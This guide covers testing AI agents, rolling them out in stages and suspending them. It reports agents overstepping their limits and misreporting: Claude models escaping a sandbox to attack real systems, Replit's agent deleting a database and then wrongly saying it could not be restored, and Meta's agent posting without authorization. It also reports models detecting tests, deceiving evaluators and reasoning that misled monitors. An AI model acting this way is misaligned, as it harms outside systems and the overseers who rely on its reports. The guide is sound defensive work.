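The test record should include the exact model version and the agent's instructions, tools, add-ons, settings and permissions. A vendor's test result is weak evidence about the shop's setup, which may use different tools. If the vendor can replace the model without notice, the shop should ask for a fixed version, because otherwise it may end up using a different agent from the one it tested.

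An agent's success rate at one job is a poor guide to its success rate at another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, describes how coding agents speed up the company's AI research. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated how often the agents completed tasks without human intervention between 1 August and 18 October. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. An employer that knew only the first figure might badly overestimate an agent's readiness for the second job.

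*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the lower figure as a 75% failure rate. This may be too harsh, since a task that needed some human help could still have ended well. However, OpenAI's researchers chose the agents' tasks, so the 79% may apply only to monitoring work they already thought suitable.

Success rates also vary with the length of the task. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The figures for March were 23% and 13%, but OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Similarly, if an employer's staff start giving an agent easier work, its success rate rises even if the agent is no better.

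### Why an agent that passes may still fail in use

Past complaints may not resemble future ones. A sample from the past year can't include complaints about a product the shop launches next month, and customers who know they are dealing with an agent may write differently. If the shop only kept records of complaints that staff settled, the sample also leaves out customers who gave up. A staged rollout has to fill these gaps with evidence from live use.

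Tests may also overstate how well an agent will behave with real customers, because a model that detects a test may give the answers evaluators expect. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). This second-hand summary gives no failure rates and doesn't show how much the problem affects an ordinary business agent.

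The shop can at least avoid obvious signs of a test, such as calling every customer "Test User" or making every parcel weigh exactly one kilogram. It could also run the same complaints twice, once with a note saying that this is an exercise. If the agent follows the refund policy more strictly when the note is included, the shop should distrust its good results.

Monitoring may not make up for unreliable tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), which draws on the institute's pre-release testing, concludes that several properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening. The paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Monitors often read the text in which a model plans its actions, but the shop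 can also compare what the agent did with the payment system's records.

### A model that failed its developer's tests

Developers test their models before release, and a very capable model can fail. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond its instructions without asking for further directions.

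OpenAI had described the same model as state-of-the-art at using computers, browsing and professional work. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, says it was expected to be much better at working without human help than GPT-6 Astra, which was released earlier that month. An employer that chose models by their benchmark scores might have picked the one that OpenAI considered unsafe to release. Neither article gives a failure rate, so it is hard to tell how far the model fell short.

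The case shows that a developer's tests can stop a release, but passing them doesn't establish that a model is safe for a particular job. OpenAI, for example, doesn't know the shop's refund policy. The shop can test for the same faults itself, for instance by making the payment tool return an error and reading what the agent tells the customer. An agent that claims to have made a refund when it hasn't fails the test, even if it handled the rest of the complaint perfectly.

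### Tests that reached real systems

A sandbox protects outsiders only if it is sealed. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations during six of those runs.

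The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Their prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

- In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
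- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester would need roughly 70,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure even once. But these failures weren't independent, since four of the six came from the same exercise. They were rare in the original tests largely because the situation that triggers them was rare. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 engaged in such behaviour about 30% of the time.

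In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup and the models' belief that everything they found was simulated. By September, it had found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and had concluded that the models were also reckless and biased towards evidence that let them continue. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of those tests had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution.

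Mythos 5 justified a real attack by insisting that it was in a simulation. This is the reverse of the usual concern about test awareness, which is that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the incident, because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but nobody had checked carefully enough that they were. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally from inside a second sandbox.

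Its other recommendations also apply to simpler tests. Prompts should give boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access"). Testers should make sure that each task can be solved, because agents that can't finish a task often look for a way outside the permitted area. An agent also needs a way to give up. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

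Some tests need internet access. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the institute deliberately gave agents access. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people and systems. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its internet controls and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

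The refund agent doesn't need internet access for its test. Before every session, someone at the shop should try from inside the sandbox to open a public website, email an outside address and reach the real payment system. All of these attempts should fail. The invented customers also need email addresses that can't belong to anyone, because the agent could otherwise email a real person if the isolation failed. If any attempt gets through, the shop should close the gap and repeat the check before it starts the agent.

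## Rolling out an agent in stages

An agent that has passed its sandbox tests has not yet dealt with real customers. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends a phased deployment, in which the organization gives the agent more access and independence as evidence accumulates, and withdraws them if the agent fails. The World Economic Forum wants the first release to have few permissions and little autonomy, and each later expansion to require new evidence and an updated authorization profile.

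### What each stage can reveal

The table applies the usual stages to the refund agent.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the shop can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running silently | Records what it would do while staff settle the complaints as usual | How often it disagrees with staff | How customers respond to it |
| Suggesting | Proposes a refund, which a clerk makes, changes or ignores | Whether its proposals save time | Errors that clerks fix without recording them |
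| Acting after approval | Pays once a supervisor approves | Whether it uses the payment system correctly | Bad refunds that the supervisor missed |
| Acting alone within limits | Settles a small share of complaints, up to $50 each | Its error rate without supervision | Rare cases and patient attackers |
| Acting more widely | Settles most complaints, perhaps with a higher cap | How it handles rare cases, attacks and busy days | Problems that develop slowly, as products and customers change |

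The silent stage gives the shop its best chance to compare the agent fairly with its clerks, because the clerks decide without seeing what the agent would do. Once they see its proposal before deciding, they are more likely to agree with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this bias anchoring. When the agent and a clerk disagree, a second employee should judge the case without knowing which decision was the agent's, since the clerk may be wrong.

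A high benchmark score is a poor reason to skip a stage, because an organization doesn't have to give a capable agent much autonomy. People easily confuse capability with autonomy. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify and measure agents.

### Widening one thing at a time

An employer can widen a rollout by adding users, giving the agent a larger share of cases, granting it more permissions or letting it make more decisions on its own. An inbox agent could go from 50 employees to 500, from newsletters to all mail, from drafting replies to sending them, or from asking before it archives a message to archiving without asking. More users and cases mostly mean more failures of the same kinds. New permissions allow new kinds of damage, and more autonomy removes a person who might have caught a mistake.

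Failures are easier to trace if the employer changes only one of an agent's limits at a time. Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 5% of complaints and makes two wrong refunds a week. The shop raises the agent's share of complaints to 25% and its refund cap from $50 to $200 on the same day, and wrong refunds rise to 20 a week. The fivefold increase in cases would explain ten of them. The other ten could come from the larger refunds or from harder complaints among the new cases, and someone has to reread the cases to find out. If the shop had changed only the share, it could have ruled out the cap immediately.

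The shop should also choose the agent's 5% of complaints at random. If a manager starts it on the easiest ones, its low error rate will be a poor guide to how it will handle the rest.

Changing one thing at a time is slow. A shop with enough complaints can save time by randomly dividing them into two groups and raising the cap for only one. It can then compare the groups over the same week, when the products and customers are the same for both.

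### Where the practice comes from

Software companies often send an update to perhaps 1% of users, watch for crashes, and then widen the release or withdraw it. Engineers call this a canary release, and it works well when a serious bug appears quickly, affects many users in the same way, and disappears once the company restores the old version.

An agent's failures are often harder to notice and undo than those of ordinary software. A crash is obvious, but if a shop's agent issues a wrong refund, it looks like any other refund until someone checks it. The shop can restore the agent's previous version in minutes, but this won't bring back the money or unsend an email. A small release may also attract little attention from attackers, who have more reason to study the agent once it handles most refunds.

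Rare cases tend to appear late. Suppose one complaint in 10,000 comes from a relative closing a dead customer's account, and the agent always handles these badly. At 100 complaints a day, the shop would see one about every 100 days, and there is a 74% chance that 3,000 complaints would include none. At 2,000 a day, one would arrive about every five days. The shop should test such cases instead of waiting for them.

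### How long a stage should last

A larger retailer's refund agent might eventually handle 2,000 complaints a day, with the same $50 cap on each refund. In the first stage where it can issue refunds without individual approval, the agent handles 5% of complaints, or 100 a day. If it gets 1% of cases wrong, its errors cost the retailer at most $50 a day on average, compared with $1,000 a day at full scale.

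The retailer can work out the length of the stage from the loss it would accept at full scale. If it would accept $100 a day, it can afford two wrong refunds of $50 among 2,000 cases, an error rate of 0.1%. By the 3/n rule, it needs 3,000 clean cases to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence:

days in the stage = 3 ÷ (highest acceptable error rate × cases per day) = 3 ÷ (0.001 × 100) = 30

A retailer willing to lose $1,000 a day would need only 300 clean cases, or three days. Later stages also collect evidence much faster:

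| Share of complaints | Cases per day | Days to reach 3,000 cases | Highest average daily loss at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 30 | $50 |
| 25% | 500 | 6 | $250 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 1.5 | $1,000 |

A stage that lasts a day and a half could miss the weekend, a sale or the end of the month. The retailer should therefore set a minimum length for every stage, such as two weeks, as well as a minimum number of cases.

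A case counts as clean only if someone has checked it. Checking 100 cases a day at three minutes each takes five hours. If the checkers notice only half of the wrong refunds, finding no errors in 3,000 cases rules out error rates above about 0.2%.

The retailer should write its rules for promoting and stopping the agent before the stage begins. It could use these:

- If the first 3,000 cases contain no wrong refund, the agent moves to 25% of complaints.
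- If they contain one, the stage continues to 4,750 cases, and the agent moves up if it makes no further mistake.
- After a second wrong refund, or any payment to a forbidden card, the agent goes back to needing approval while staff look for the cause.

The next table shows how well these rules separate good agents from bad ones, if errors are independent and the checkers catch them all.

| True error rate | Chance of promotion | Highest average daily loss at full scale |
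|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 93% | $10 |
| 0.02% | 78% | $20 |
| 0.1% | 8% | $100 |
| 1% | Almost none | $1,000 |

An agent with a 1% error rate would make its second wrong refund after about 200 cases on average, so the retailer would stop it in about two days at a cost of at most $100. The rules would also stop about a fifth of agents with a 0.02% error rate, even though the retailer would be happy to have them. The retailer could reduce these false alarms by allowing more errors over a longer stage. It shouldn't restart the count after each error, because even a poor agent would eventually pass by luck.

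The stopping rule has to change as the agent takes on more work. At full scale, an agent with a 0.02% error rate makes a wrong refund every two and a half days, so a limit of two wrong refunds would soon stop it. The retailer could instead investigate if it finds more than 14 wrong refunds in a week, which matches the two a day it decided to accept.

These calculations cover only ordinary mistakes, so the retailer still needs a daily cap on refunds to limit losses from an attack. With 100 cases a day and an average refund of $25, the agent should pay out no more than about $2,500 on a normal day. A $3,000 cap would limit those losses without interrupting ordinary work.

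A promotion gate should also require the agent to provide some benefit. The World Economic Forum suggests measures such as accuracy compared with staff, time per case and the cost of running the agent. If clerks spend as long checking the agent's refunds as they used to spend making them, the retailer has little reason to promote the agent, even if it has made no mistakes.

### How well people catch bad actions

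The middle stages rely on human approval for safety, but the best recent evidence on agents is discouraging. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval of each action in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automated check for many customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people were careless.

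Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the check had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

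The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after repeated requests. But even at the start, the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands, so rest alone wouldn't have made them reliable.

Anthropic sells the automated check, so it has an interest in this result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer protecting a live system. A supervisor may find a suspicious refund easier to understand than a computer command. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

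Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have used each for different work.

People did better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. When a model screened the actions first and passed them only the suspicious ones,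 people blocked 53.9%.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask", and they usually said yes when the agent asked. Fewer interruptions therefore don't guarantee closer attention. The exact gap is uncertain because the simulation took only minutes and put nothing real at risk, and because Yan added some people to the third group without random assignment.

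The wording of an agent's request for approval also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often review works.

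### What changes with experience

Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an early 2026 Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic cautions in the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier), that the product requires approval by default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting its settings to suit them.

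Users of coding agents also do much of their checking after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding sessions, found that people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but corrected or objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. Checking afterwards can work for code, which a programmer can usually revise before release, but it works badly for refunds, because by then the customer already has the money.

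A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence for promoting an agent. Suppose 5% of the refund agent's proposals are wrong and supervisors catch 13.6% of those, the same share as Anthropic's testers caught. They would reject about 0.7% of all proposals, and the shop might conclude from the 99.3% approval rate that the agent was ready to act alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust.

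### Making approval work better

The most obvious remedy is to ask people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so more requests can make oversight worse. This result comes from modelling, not observing people, and Yan's third group shows that asking less often may not help when the remaining requests are badly chosen. But no employer can have people approve everything for long. At three minutes each, approving the retailer's 2,000 complaints a day would take 100 hours, the daily work of about 13 full-time staff.

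Under the refund agent's authorization profile, supervisors already handle only refunds above the cap, and ordinary software can check the smaller ones against the original order. Anthropic's experiment gives some support for automated checks, though the shop would have to test its own. The people who run the system should also decide which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against leaving that choice to the agent.

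People may review a whole plan more carefully than a single step. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, but only 3% of its individual requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted a different design rather than because they saw a danger. Still, an inbox agent could show its owner 20 proposed deletions together instead of asking 20 times.

Mitchell and colleagues list many other remedies, drawn mostly from research on older kinds of automation. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, take mandatory breaks, and regularly do the task without AI to keep their skills. Employers could also separate reviewers from anyone who benefits when the agent gets approval. These ideas are sensible, but most have not been tested on people supervising agents.

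Organizations can also plant errors, similar to the World Economic Forum's test cases with known answers, to estimate how many real mistakes get through. Suppose the shop hides 50 wrong refunds among a month's proposals and supervisors catch 40, or 80%. If they also reject eight real mistakes, the agent probably made about ten, of which two got through. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The payment system also has to recognize and block the planted refunds.

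Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start acting to satisfy the metric. For example, a supervisor who knows the shop flags four-second approvals can wait ten seconds and then approve without reading.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the approval screen should show whether the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. One person interviewed for the study refused several requests, but the agent then tried another route. The shop's software should therefore block a refused refund in every form, including two smaller refunds that add up to the same amount.

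### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's trial of an agent that renews prescriptions is one of the best-documented staged deployments by a public body. In January 2026, the state temporarily relaxed its rules for the company Doctronic. The agent can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't issue new prescriptions, change treatments or handle controlled substances. Healthesystems describes a 12-month pilot with three phases. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards.

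By August, seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time. The agent referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

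The 97% figure favors the agent because each recommendation had two chances to be approved. Doctronic's own physicians also made the judgments, although the state has started an independent review. Doctronic says it can adjust the agent to approve more renewals. If it does, the agreement figures will describe an earlier version, and the state should require a new set of reviewed cases.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It also relayed Doctronic's own analyses, which rated disagreements between the agent and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside security test had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most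 measurements of them for later phases. The update omits the number of renewals and the agreement rate needed to leave phase one, so readers can't tell how close the agent was to the next phase.

A second Utah pilot has clearer gates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires an agent from the company Legion to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests, which they review before release. The agent then needs more than 99% agreement on the next 1,000, which physicians review after release, before review moves to monthly random samples. An agent with four disagreements would pass the first gate, the most it allows, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 3.7%, by the same method as the 3/n rule. If the two pilots measure agreement in the same way, Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail Legion's first gate.

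The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted the board beforehand. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That addresses the danger to patients in phase one, but not the board's complaint that medical experts should have reviewed the plan first. The two sides later formed a joint working group.

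Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that such designs let human review become occasional. Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample for Doctronic's second phase, which is looser than the full review Healthesystems describes. If 1% of 1,000 renewals were wrong, a 10% sample would contain about one of the ten errors. The state can therefore use sampling to detect whether the agent is getting worse, but sampling does little for the patients affected by the other nine errors. It makes sense only after fuller review has shown that errors are rare and mostly mild.

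By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed four companies in the state's program and reported that two health systems had signed on. The program's growth doesn't mean that each agent is ready for more freedom, so each still needs its own gates.

### Testing on staff before customers

Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, started by having its employees test a financial assistant that can plan and carry out transactions, according to Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (November 2025). Retail Banker International reported 12,000 trials and said a public launch would follow in early 2026. Lloyds planned to add products gradually, including mortgages and car finance. Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI* later described a full customer rollout as a milestone for 2026.

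Lloyds was planning to expand both the group of users and the permitted tasks, with employees encountering the first errors. But 12,000 trials among 7,000 people is fewer than two each on average, which is enough to find confusing answers but not problems that develop over months. Bank staff also know financial terms that customers may not. The figures only count trials, so they don't show how often the assistant was wrong or what result would have delayed the launch.

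Anthropic rolled out its automated check in a similar order. It used the check for its own work, then offered it to customers as an option, and then made it the default for individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The check stayed optional for longer at large organizations so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic published more evidence than Lloyds, but nearly all of it predates the new default, so it doesn't show whether harm fell afterwards.

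### Staff who won't wait

If the stages are too slow, employees who want an agent now may install their own. Some evidence suggests that people get around controls that slow them down. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. It also says that Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted the automated check because fatigue from approval requests was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Both examples involve approval requests in a tool people already had, so they are only a rough guide to how employees would react to waiting three months for an agent.

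An employer can meet some of the demand for an agent by expanding who can use it faster than what it is allowed to do. Suppose 1,000 employees want an inbox agent and the employer has planned a 30-day trial with 50 of them, leaving the other 950 without one in the meantime. If a short test goes well, the employer could give all 1,000 a version that reads recent mail and drafts replies, and let only the original 50 try one that sends them. The World Economic Forum similarly recommends starting with uses that organizations can deploy within weeks and whose errors they can reverse.

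The limited version still needs safeguards, because 1,000 agents reading mail can leak more information than 50 can. An employee who wants an agent to answer customers overnight will also get little use from a version that only drafts replies, and may keep using OpenClaw at home. The employer can give the employee a reason to wait by publishing the conditions for the next stage and the agent's progress towards them, such as "2,100 of 3,000 cases checked, no wrong replies".

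## Suspending and renewing permission after incidents and updates

An agent can still fail after reaching the last stage of its rollout. Permitted agents have taken down a service at Amazon, triggered a data exposure at Meta and deleted a live database belonging to a customer of the software company Replit. In October 2026, thieves used Binance's own AI tools in a theft of $6.3 billion. An organization therefore has to be able to suspend an agent quickly, and should treat every approval as temporary.

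### Amazon's 13-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, let its coding agent Kiro change a live system. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A service that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing was then disrupted for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Kiro had the same permissions as the person using it. The engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

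Amazon blames the outage on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon later introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

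Both descriptions of the incident say that somebody had too much access and that an agent used it to delete something important, which is most of what matters to another employer. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but Amazon's explanation doesn't show that one would have. Using an account without permission to delete live systems would have prevented the outage in either case.

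Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had further trouble in March, with four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards among the contributing factors. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

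### Bad advice at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the agent posted an answer without authorization. Another employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours staff could access sensitive company and user data they had no right to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited this.

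The agent was supposed to help one engineer, but it could post to a forum that others relied on. Software should have blocked the post until the engineer approved it. That would have fixed only part of the problem, because the second employee could have received the same bad advice from a chatbot. Meta also needed a check on any change that opens sensitive data to more people, whoever suggests it. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, which includes Meta's confirmation of the incident, mentions no later change to the agent or its permissions.

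### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which could write code and run it against his live database. According to his posts and press reports at the time, he had told the agent to make no further changes. It deleted the database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

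Lemkin's instruction was only text that the agent could fail to follow. Nothing separated the development database from the live one, so a mistake made during development could damage live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate the two automatically. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

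### The hijacked tools at Binance

Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that US authorities blamed North Korean hackers. North Korea denies it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarizes Binance's incident report, which describes five months of preparation:

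- In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's duties and colleagues.
- In September, someone posing as a project director interviewed another engineer for a job. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
- On 20 October, the attackers used the infected computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two engineers who worked on its wallets.
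- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and others.

EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that one of the wallet engineers' devices held a token, a kind of digital key, that let its holder deploy software. Neither article explains what the AI tools were allowed to do, how the attackers used them or whether they were agents, so it is unclear what safeguard the tools lacked. The token, however, clearly gave too much access to be kept on a laptop.

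People disagree about how much AI mattered. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new part was the attackers' use of the victim's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, and concludes, "None of it required a model." But Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was "making hacking so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

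Segal's account fits this theft better than Zhao's remark, which is about AI used by the attackers themselves and so has no counterpart in the published sequence of events. The internal tools may still have been essential, because they helped the attackers get from the infected computer to the engineers who had the token. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the attackers had another route.

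EconoTimes reports that Binance has since rebuilt the AI tools and the wallet system, replaced devices and disabled the related credentials. Binance also plans to invite independent experts to review the incident.

### Why permission goes out of date

An employer approves a particular combination of model, tools, permissions and human checks, and any of them can change without anyone deciding to take a new risk.

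The vendor may replace the model an agent runs on. If each monthly update has a 5% chance of making an agent seriously worse at its job, the chance of at least one such update in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The World Economic Forum warns that many of an organization's agents may share one model, so a single flaw can affect all of them.

New tools can be just as important. If an agent already reads customer records and sends messages, letting it open web pages gives it all three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two.

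Permissions tend to accumulate because people ask for access when they need it and rarely ask to have it removed. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to the company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, even though the insider isn't in the IT group allowed to do so. An employer can limit the build-up of permissions by giving temporary access an end date.

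Finally, staff may stop checking. The authorization profile still lists human approval as a control, but approval fatigue can leave it doing very little.

### Monitoring and renewal

In the World Economic Forum's monitoring phase, a named manager is responsible for the live agent. Staff must be able to reconstruct each consequential action, including what the agent read, which tools it used, who approved the action and what happened next. They repeat the original tests at set intervals, investigate near misses as well as incidents, and ask people who know the work whether a change in the agent's behaviour matters.

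The Forum calls for containing an agent immediately if it gathers unusual data or credentials, tries to influence what its supervisors see, persists after a reset, or deliberately underperforms in tests. An ordinary employer can check its logs for unusual access, but would find deliberate underperformance much harder to recognize.

Some events also require the organization to reauthorize the agent without waiting for the next scheduled review. The table lists the events the Forum identifies, with invented examples for the online shop's refund agent.

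| Trigger | Example | What to do before renewing permission |
|---|---|---|
| New scope or context | The agent starts handling complaints from Canada | Check Canadian consumer law and test Canadian complaints |
| New tool | It can open links that customers send | Repeat the tests with hostile messages |
| More authority | Its refund limit rises from $50 to $200 | Pass the promotion gate for the new limit |
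| Incident | It pays some customers twice | Find the cause and add the case to the tests |
| Drift | It refuses twice as many refunds as it did last month | Have staff judge a sample of the refusals |
| Higher risk class | The shop starts selling medical devices | Reconsider the agent's limits and who must sign |

The list doesn't include new model versions. The Forum requires the team to assess a model swap, and to get new authorization if the swap affects what the agent may do in practice. That leaves too much room for judgment. A new model can behave differently with the same permissions, so the shop should add model updates to its triggers and at least rerun its tests. If the agent passes and nothing else has changed, the operations owner could renew permission the same day.

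Scheduled reviews may also find problems too late. Suppose an update raises the error rate of a large retailer's refund agent from 0.1% to 0.5%. At 2,000 complaints a day, the agent would make eight more wrong refunds daily, which at $50 each could cost up to $36,000 over three months. If staff check 100 random cases a day, they will find one wrong refund every two days on average, compared with one every ten days before the update. The retailer could check 1,000 cases on the day after an update and expect to find five errors instead of one, but this would take 50 hours of staff time.

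### How to suspend an agent

Suppose a vendor updates the shop's refund agent overnight, and the new version pays twice whenever the payment system is slow to confirm a refund. By mid-afternoon it has made 72 payments of $25, which sets off the shop's $1,800 alert. Of these payments, 24 are duplicates. The shop should respond in this order:

1. **Stop the agent.** The duty manager pauses it, along with any scheduled tasks and helper agents it has started. Pausing is better than deleting, because the agent's memory may help to explain the failure.
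2. **Revoke its credentials.** IT cancels its passwords, access tokens and open sessions. If an attacker may have copied them, IT should do this at the same time as the pause.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Someone copies the records of payments, messages, approvals and software versions to storage that neither the agent nor the team running it can change.
4. **Reverse its actions.** Staff cancel the duplicate refunds that haven't cleared and try to recover the others. They work from the payment system's records because the agent's own account may be wrong, as Lemkin found.
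5. **Decide what it may do next.** The risk owner narrows the agent's permissions or withdraws it.

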